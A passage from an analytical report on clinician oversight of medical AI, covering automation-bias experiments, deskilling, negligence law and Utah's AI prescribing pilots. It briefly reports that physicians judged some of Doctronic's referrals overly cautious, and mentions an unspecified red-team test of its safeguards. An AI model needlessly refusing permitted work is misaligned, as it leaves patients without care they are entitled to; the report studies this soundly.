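
#### What happens to the patients

Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as a correct diagnosis or a treatment that follows guidelines, and not whether patients get better. He cites a recent randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model gave clinicians advice. The clinicians recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the treatment failed about as often as it did without the AI. (A later section looks at how regulators could measure outcomes.)

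The Kenyan trial gives neither side much support, because it compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it and had no group in which the AI acted alone. Emanuel could argue that the clinicians made the AI's advice less effective, while a defender of oversight could argue that better advice made no difference to patients, whoever gave it. The trial is still a strong reason not to treat a higher score on diagnosis as proof of better health.

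Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that American doctors misdiagnose patients about 12 million times a year. But Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors get diagnoses wrong, and that this is one reason to run the studies. If doctors in ordinary clinics err as often as he suspects, AI could be well short of perfect and still be an improvement.

#### What else a doctor does

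Whyte's other answer was that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks". Wachter makes the same point by comparing doctors to doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but expensive buildings still employ them, and they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors similarly break bad news and help patients decide between treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doctor in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, could kill someone.

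Both sides conflate talking with patients and approving the software's output. A doctor can explain a prognosis, or talk a frightened patient through her options, without approving every dose the software calculates. Wachter's argument is a good reason for patients to have a doctor, but it doesn't justify a law that makes the doctor sign each renewal of a blood-pressure tablet. The evidence that the doctor's sign-off does harm doesn't justify taking the doctor away either.

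## How well clinicians catch AI errors, and who answers for the misses

Whether a doctor's review improves on the software depends partly on how many errors she corrects, and correcting them can have drawbacks for her. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who finds a lump on a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer.

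| | The lump is harmless | The lump is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the AI's result | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps other harmful care | The patient gets a prompt diagnosis |
| She overrides it | The patient avoids the biopsy, but she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient | Treatment comes late, and the patient may sue her |

Accepting the AI's result is easier for the doctor whether or not it is right. If the biopsy is unnecessary, the patient bears most of the harm, and few people would blame the doctor for following up a warning. So she might order it even when she is fairly sure the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

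Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. They write that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before acting on them. That overstates the law, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act also allows monitoring. But the vast majority of products on sale do rely on a clinician to verify their outputs, according to Hardian Health.

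### Wrong advice about breast and brain scans

Nobody has reproduced the thyroid case in an experiment. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no study has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice during a live scan. The evidence comes from studies of people reading stored images or written reports.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

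Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases and asked them what to do next for each patient. Half of the readings came with a misleading estimate of cancer risk. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is closer to the thyroid case because it tested false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without.

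| Experiment | What the percentages measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct rating, with right / wrong advice | 79.7% / 19.8% | 82.3% / 45.5% |
| Atman and colleagues | Correct next step, with right / wrong advice | 77.3% / 45.3% | 90.7% / 89.3% |
| Brain aneurysms | Scan rated as clear, without AI / with a false alarm | 63.3% / 23.3% | 63.3% / 63.3% |

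Inexperienced readers did badly in all three experiments. The most worrying result in Atman and colleagues' study was that early-stage residents chose the right next step for 48% of the cancers that the AI rated as low risk, compared with 92% when the AI was right.

The results for experienced readers are less consistent. Atman and colleagues' advanced residents were still trainees, yet they resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. This may be because the residents worked from written reports that described what the images showed, while the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The misleading estimates the residents saw also typically differed from the correct ones by about 41 percentage points, so a resident who knew the subject could see that the number didn't fit the report.

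The readers in the mammogram experiment also overrode about one in five correct suggestions. With these figures, the break-even formula implies that review by the most experienced group does harm once the software is more than about 72% accurate. For the least experienced group, the threshold is about 49%. These thresholds are rough because two competent radiologists can disagree by one BI-RADS category.

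In all three experiments, no patient's health depended on the answer, and the advice was wrong far more often than it would be from software in clinical use. Clinicians might still do no better in practice, because a radiologist who sees a serious AI error once a month may be less watchful than one who has seen several in the past hour.

AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag disease. In an eye-tracking study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with AI and 71% without it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a reader who waits for prompts can do worse than one without AI.

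Some of these mistakes have little to do with AI. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert. Physicians might make similar mistakes if the advice came from a confident senior colleague instead of AI.

### Physicians who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of wrong advice from ChatGPT, which *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) had set out in advance. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases.

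That group reasoned significantly less accurately than the group with error-free advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. An oversight mandate would make every doctor look at the output, which could make the effect larger.

The course evidently didn't make these physicians immune to AI errors. But every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. A legislature that wanted to rely on training would need that comparison.

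### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A reviewer who can catch errors today may get worse at it after several years of working with AI. The main evidence for this *deskilling*, a clinician's loss of ability through reliance on AI, comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues studied only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI software, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

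This was an observational study, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have varied with the season. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

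| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, doctors may recover their skill once they stop using AI. But the software did not measurably help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a modest loss hard to detect.

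The software might even help teach trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with it performed better afterwards, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

A mandate to keep a doctor in charge would not have prevented the decline in the Polish endoscopists' skill, if it was real, because they already held the instrument and made every decision. To preserve skill, a rule would have to make doctors do some of the work without AI, or at least make hospitals test how well they work without it.

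### When review becomes a signature

Suppose a doctor has to approve 200 AI-drafted prescription renewals a day. At two minutes each, she would need six hours and 40 minutes. If her employer allows one hour, she has 18 seconds for each renewal. If the software makes one serious mistake in 1,000 renewals, one will reach her about every five working days. The records of her other 999 approvals would look the same whether or not she had read the renewals.

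In a *Lancet* viewpoint quoted by HIFA (2026), a health information network, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review often turns into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals" because of time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, thinks human oversight will remain important. But she told Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, that it is unrealistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output.

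The burden of checking AI output also grows with each new product. Hardian Health, which has a commercial interest in more autonomous devices, points out that one clinic may use several AI tools, each with its own biases and limitations. A doctor who checks the output of them all has to remember which tool makes which mistakes.

More time would not solve every problem, because some failures don't appear in any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis alarm from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Doctors could notice the false alarms, but a missed case produced no alert for them to approve or reject.

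### Price's case against relying on the clinician

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, divides the oversight of medical AI among national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that adopts a product, and the clinician who uses it. Much of the work falls to the clinician, and Price argues that most clinicians are poorly prepared for it.

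One of Price's examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's physical environment. A doctor elsewhere who saw a confident result on one patient's X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this. He also reports that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with a disclosure of the racial make-up of their data, so a doctor often couldn't check whether the data included patients like hers.

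According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewing clinicians a clear and limited role for now, with training and continuing support. In the long term, he wants AI that works safely without constant review. The FDA would have developers test their products with minimal clinician oversight, including in places with little medical expertise, and experts would later audit random samples.

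Price's best idea is to test products without a specialist checking their output. If a product is safe only with that check, the test would reveal this before a rural clinic bought it. It would also show how much a reviewer adds, which a test of doctor and software together cannot do. His audits would be harder to arrange where they matter most because, as he acknowledges, smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the staff to test AI locally. A regulator would probably have to organise those audits centrally or make the developer pay for them.

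### Monitoring that waits for a complaint

Putting a human on the loop removes the 200 daily approvals, but the doctor then relies on the software to pass on the cases it can't handle. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the human monitor to a school principal who "doesn’t know there’s a problem until a student appears" at the office. They say AI is much worse at recognising its limits than at passing medical exams. They also doubt that companies will build more cautious systems unless regulators push them to.

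Patients may not report the failure either. A patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed by software may blame the resulting dizziness on age, and a patient whose eye test gave a false negative feels fine. If monitoring covers only complaints and escalated cases, both errors are recorded as successes.

This criticism applies most strongly to monitoring that relies only on escalation. A random audit would include patients who never complained, but a small sample can easily miss a rare error, as the earlier example of ChestLink's X-ray reports showed. For prescription renewals, auditors could also phone some patients and compare the software's decisions with later hospital admissions. That would cost more than reading a sample of files, but it could uncover harm missing from them.

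When the software escalates a case, a summary that leaves out one symptom may mislead the doctor who takes over. Goodman and Morgan want trials of how much information such a summary should contain and how to present it.

### What helps a reviewer

Human review can catch serious AI errors. In the experiments, experienced readers resisted every kind of false advice better than beginners did. In ordinary practice, radiologists in the German mammography study described earlier found cancer in 20 women whose images the software had labelled normal.

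People seem to work best with AI when its output is easy to check. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients (also summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*), doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software's help and 40.4% without it. The software marked spots on the screen for the doctor to look at again. A doctor checking a full diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning behind it. That may be why language models have helped doctors less, although no trial has tested this explanation directly.

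*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written or visual explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It might work better for doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This would make it harder to adopt the AI's answer without thinking, but it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. It therefore suits a suspected cancer better than a routine prescription renewal.

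According to Duke Health's *Comment*, review is meaningful only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. A legislature could turn some of these conditions into requirements that an inspector can check, such as a maximum number of approvals per hour. Such a limit would make full review expensive, which is a reason to reserve it for uncertain or dangerous cases and to assign those cases to experienced staff.

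The best evidence from live care that doctors don't simply copy AI comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that wrote patient assessments for specialists. The researchers did hardly better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence that doctors catch errors, because a doctor who never read the assessment would also have written ordinary notes.

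Hospitals could measure how often reviewers catch errors by occasionally inserting a known mistake into the review queue and withdrawing it before it reached the patient. If reviewers caught four in five of these mistakes, the hospital would have a good argument for keeping them, but at one in five, requiring more signatures would not make patients much safer.

### What a doctor risks by following or rejecting AI

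A harmed patient usually has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the doctor fell below the standard of care. Few courts have considered AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) works out how existing English law would apply.

Under that law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. Berz concludes that a doctor may use an AI tool if regulators have approved it, it suits the patient and the patient has given informed consent. She is obliged to use it only if an authoritative body such as NICE has also endorsed it and its developer has disclosed enough about its data and limits for her to judge it. Berz writes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

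Froomkin and colleagues predict that courts will require AI once it is demonstrably better than doctors. Berz objects that software which beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor treating a particular patient. It could also do better overall while harming patients with rare conditions or those underrepresented in its data. These are good reasons to allow exceptions, but they are less convincing as a defence for a doctor who ignored a well-tested tool without a particular reason to distrust it. Berz also says that mere unease would not excuse such a doctor once the tool had been endorsed and explained.

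Suppose NICE had recommended the tool for patients like the one in the thyroid case. The endocrinologist could still override it, but she would need a clinical reason, such as scan features typical of a cyst. If she accepted the result, she would usually be within reasonable practice. She could still be negligent if she had used the tool on a type of patient its developer had excluded, or if other evidence clearly contradicted the result.

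Relying on a reassuring result can be more dangerous. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating after an AI tool fails to flag a brain tumour. NICE's endorsement of the tool would help her defence, but the possible harm is so grave that she might have had a duty to investigate further if she couldn't see any reason for the result. This gives doctors a legal reason to order more tests even when the software is usually right.

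Berz would also require that doctors be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the AI made a recommendation before the law expects them to follow it. This is the weakest part of her framework, because some of the explanations she suggests are of a kind that can increase trust in wrong answers, and she concedes that they can overwhelm doctors. Her suggestion that software should warn when a patient is unlike those in its training data is more promising.

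Good records would protect doctors in either case. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it was required to keep. Berz cites a case where an employer never took the noise measurements the law required, and the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably as a result. A hospital that deleted the AI's output, or never recorded why the doctor disagreed with it, could be treated the same way.

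### Who answers when nobody reviewed the case

Toro-Tobon and colleagues and Hardian Health both object that human review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A legal mandate strengthens this effect. If the law requires a doctor to check each result, she can hardly deny that catching errors was her job, and the developer can argue that she should have caught any she missed.

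The mandate leaves the developer liable for a defective product. But an injured patient may find it easier to show that a doctor approved an obvious mistake than to prove a flaw in a model whose workings nobody outside the company can see. The doctor, who had 18 seconds to notice the error, could then end up paying for it.

How often this happens is still unknown. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. These claims are too few and too recent to show who usually pays.

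If no doctor reviewed the AI's output, the patient could sue the hospital or the developer, but neither claim would be simple. Even a well-tested system makes some mistakes, so an error alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Several companies may have built, adapted and installed the software, which can make it hard to show who was at fault. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee. The EU proposed a directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it.

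A legislature could make the company that sells an autonomous service liable by statute, which would protect patients more reliably than the voluntary contract that IDx-DR's maker offers clinics. Berz also mentions dividing liability among the companies and hospitals involved, or creating a *no-fault scheme* that compensates patients without requiring proof of carelessness. A no-fault scheme would suit prescription renewals, where the harm may be easier to establish than its cause inside the software. Developers would need to pay more into the scheme when their products caused more harm, or they would have less reason to prevent mistakes.

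None of these arrangements would give the patient a person who can explain the decision. Berz thinks a clinician must be ready to explain it, however good the system becomes. A clinic could meet part of that demand by naming a doctor who investigates complaints and can stop the service, even if she doesn't approve each case. She would answer for how the clinic used the software, which she can control, and not for an individual output she never saw.

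## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah's pilots apply the idea that a named doctor can be responsible for software without approving every case. Each prescription carries a doctor's name, and the doctor reviews fewer cases as the software passes each stage. The state hopes to learn how much review is needed, but most of its evidence so far comes from the stage in which doctors still approve every case.

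### What the sandbox law waives

In 2024 the Utah legislature passed Senate Bill 149, which created the state's AI office and a regulatory sandbox. In the sandbox, the state can suspend particular rules for one company, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026) lets the office do this by contract with the company and the agencies that regulate its field.

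The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot grant relief from a prescribing rule without the signature of the Division of Professional Licensing, and that an agreement changes the rule for only one company. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of 12 months each. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement allows only one extension.

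The relief is mainly a promise by the licensing division not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's software or against a clinician who merely lends a name to the renewals. The agreement also excused the software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The AI office later listed better rules on electronic records and continuity of care among its changes to the pilot, in slides for the medical board (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

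Privacy and malpractice law still apply, and an injured patient can sue. Companies must insure themselves against harm from the AI or show that they can pay for it, and they may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Doctronic must also send monthly reports and disclose any adverse outcome it "becomes aware" of, which leaves out harm that nobody reports.

### Doctronic's launch and drug list

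Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The drug list had about 190 entries, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, vitamins and several blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances and, according to Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, all injectable drugs. Lisinopril and spironolactone, which can raise potassium dangerously when taken together, are both on the list. Pavelle says the software checks for interactions at every renewal.

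Before the software verifies a prescription and questions the patient, it must disclose that it is AI, and the patient must acknowledge this. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The pharmacy receives a renewal labelled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

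Doctronic had little evidence on renewals when it applied. Its proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the study, and KSL reports that nobody had reviewed it independently. The study also didn't test whether the software could notice that a drug a patient has taken for years no longer suits them, which safe renewal requires.

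Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. He is right that the company could have tested its software on old renewal requests first. But the opening phase produces the missing data while a doctor approves every prescription. The lack of earlier data would matter much more if the state had let the software renew prescriptions on its own from the start.

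### The licensing board's letter

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. (KSL dates the letter to March. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, had spoken to the board that month.) The 11 of the board's 14 members who signed it complained that they had heard of the agreement only after the service was live. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

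Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, gave KSL the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. The software's questions do cover new medical events, so his example is mainly a reason to test whether they would reveal the ulcer.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that physicians were already reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

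The first answer was a good reason not to suspend the opening phase, but it did not address the board's worry about later phases. The state has since largely accepted the criticism about consultation. Boyd's office set up a working group with the board and asked for its help with about 40 new proposals. That is a lot of work for volunteers who also have patients, and it supports the objection that sandboxes take too much of a regulator's time to spread widely.

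### Security tests and removed drugs

An outside *red team*, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report from about three months after launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the findings only in general terms. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the software from supplying controlled substances.

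That conclusion leaves out atypical users, such as someone who wants a drug that a doctor would refuse. In the first phase, such a person would have to get past both the software and the reviewing physician. In the second phase, the prescription would reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed it, so the state should test the software against such users again before allowing that phase to begin.

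The state removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The office's list of changes includes no others, so the blood thinners that worried Smith apparently remain.

### The threshold of 250

Under the original agreement, physicians would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Then they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

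The state now applies the first threshold to each medication group separately. A group can move to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and eye drugs. If these are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can leave the first phase.

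The new threshold is a clear improvement. Under the old one, 250 renewals of hay-fever tablets and vitamins could have allowed the AI to renew blood thinners without review. The AI will now gain autonomy first for the groups of drugs it renews most often, and a rarely used group may stay under full review for years.

Fierce Healthcare and Dinsmore both describe a check of about 10% of cases in the second phase, once prior approval ends, but the agreement and the state's April letter provide for a review of every case. The office's published list of contract changes does not include a cut to 10%, so the full review probably still applies. This matters because going straight from approving every prescription to checking a 10% sample would skip the stage best able to reveal problems with prescriptions issued without prior approval.

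Doctronic had not begun renewals without prior approval in August, when Fierce Healthcare described the pilot, or in November, when Tanner did. The original 12-month term ended in October. Tanner's account implies that the state extended it, but the office's FAQ gives October 2026 as the end date and mentions only that any continuation would need a decision. Doctronic therefore spent its entire first term in the opening phase, so the pilot had tested renewals with a human in the loop for most of a year but had not tested autonomous renewal.

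### Results from the first five months

The main published results appeared in May 2026 and cover the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The company's headline figure is that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

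The 97% figure is too high because only the disagreements went to a second physician. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first had approved. For a fair estimate, the company would also have to send a second physician a random sample of the cases in which the AI and the first physician agreed.

The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to humans. Physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical referrals and called the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more would save patients a wait, but the figures above come from the more cautious version. The agreement allows for regular software updates and doesn't require a new count of reviewed cases after each one. The FDA was stricter with IDx-DR, whose maker follows a protocol that specifies which changes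 need a new submission.

In its slides for the board, the AI office reports that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. If that is correct, 91% may be close to the highest agreement rate any system could achieve, since software can't agree with both doctors when they disagree with each other. However, Doctronic's own physicians did the review, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review of the data.

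According to the office's status report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor or, at worst, moderate. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as praise for the service's languages and round-the-clock hours, because it had left most measurement of benefits for later phases.

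Those measurements will need to include whether patients take their medicines more regularly. Pavelle blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He says obstacles to getting a prescription, including cost, cause about 30% of the problem, so even by his figures most missed medication has other causes. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh question how much automated renewal can help, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper summarised in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. They point out that it does nothing about cost, side effects or confusing instructions.

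### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's software starts new treatments, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. A patient with acne photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, or sends the patient to a physician. It can select only treatments that clinicians have approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot excludes patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

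Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and HealthDay (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The service opened on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year unless the state extends it. Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, then review them after they go out, and later check at least 10% of them each month. In the first stage, the AI office requires two physicians to approve each prescription independently, though some news reports mention only one. HealthDay puts the second stage at 400 more patients, or 500 in total, with weekly reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology gives 500 patients and daily reviews, but the AI office, like HealthDay, says the reviews are weekly. In the last stage, physicians also review every case with a reported side effect or a clinical disagreement.

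Nolla needs the office's approval to advance. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out two conditions. The reviewing physicians must agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions, and the software must not miss any *hard stop*, a rule that blocks a prescription for an unsuitable patient. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians would then go back to approving every prescription.

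The second physician is a useful addition because Nolla's first stage could show how often two doctors agree with each other. If they agree on only 93% of patients, a 95% target for the software would make little sense. Nolla already claims that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, but that is the company's own figure. When HealthDay reported on the pilot in early November, the later stages had not begun.

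### The other pilots and the outside evaluators

Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs, mainly common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes it as narrower than Doctronic's, with a ban on benzodiazepines and antipsychotics as well as controlled substances. The software must hand the case over to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania. Legion's agreement has the strictest numerical targets.

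| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | More than 98% | At least 95% |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Next 400 patients |
| Final stage | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

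Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both of the other companies' tests. The comparison is rough, because a request for more information is not a refusal, but the state should publish a minimum for Doctronic before any drug group advances.

August AI will also renew existing prescriptions, for adults in stable condition. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to diagnose pelvic floor problems in women and draft home exercise plans, which physical therapists will check in the first phase. Neither pilot had started by early October, and both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

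TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that called for independent evaluation of Doctronic's pilot and public reports on its performance. The state has moved in that direction. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals, and for pilots like Nolla's, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and try to break the safeguards. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Unlike decision logs, their patient records could show what happened after a renewal.

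### What the gates can show

If the true rate of serious adverse events is *p*, the probability that Nolla's first 500 patients all avoid one is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A record of 500 patients without an event would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were above 0.6%, but it is consistent with any lower rate. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* patients without an event, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

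| Patients without a serious event | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious events among 10,000 patients, which would be shocking for an acne cream. Nobody expects a rate that high because of what doctors already know about these creams, and 500 patients add little to that knowledge. The 0.6% limit also assumes that somebody notices every event.

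Some patients on blood thinners bleed seriously even with excellent care, so serious bleeds will occur in any large pilot, whoever renews the prescriptions. To find out whether the software causes more of them, the state would need a comparison group of patients whose doctors renew the same drugs in the usual way, but none of the gates requires one.

The agreement rates are also uncertain. If physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 89% to 98%. A gate based on 100 cases is fairly good at stopping poor software, but it will often hold back software that meets the standard. Software with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and software with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. Legion's larger first stage gives a more precise estimate. If physicians agree with 246 of its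 250 requests, just enough to pass, the interval runs from about 96% to 99.6%.

How strict the "zero missed hard stops" condition is depends on how many patients should have been stopped. Suppose only 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients are unsuitable and the software stops them all. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The evaluators could get a much better estimate by testing the software on several hundred invented patients, each with a reason for refusal. Some of these patients would have to reveal a pregnancy only indirectly, because the reviewing physician reads the same questionnaire as the software and could miss it too.

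The monthly checks in the last stage can miss rare errors, just as the audits of ChestLink's X-ray reports can. If Nolla issues 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 20. Even if 1% of its prescriptions were dangerous, about four in five such samples would contain no dangerous ones.

The main limitation is that agreement with doctors cannot show that software is better than doctors, and a larger sample would not change that. If a doctor were right about 90% of renewals and the software were right about all of them, they would agree on 90% of cases, and the software would fail a 95% agreement threshold. Software that matched the doctor on every renewal, including the mistakes, would score 100%. The score may also be too high if physicians see the software's recommendation before they decide, since automation bias makes them more likely to accept it.

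A high score still means that patients get roughly the decision a doctor would have made, which is a sensible minimum before anyone reduces the doctor's role. But it does not show whether the physicians' review corrects more errors than it adds. Utah could find out during the opening phase if the independent reviewers judged the disagreements and a sample of the agreed cases, as suggested earlier, without knowing which answer came from the software. Only the second phase can show whether patients or pharmacists behave differently when no doctor has seen the prescription.

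### Whether federal law lets software prescribe

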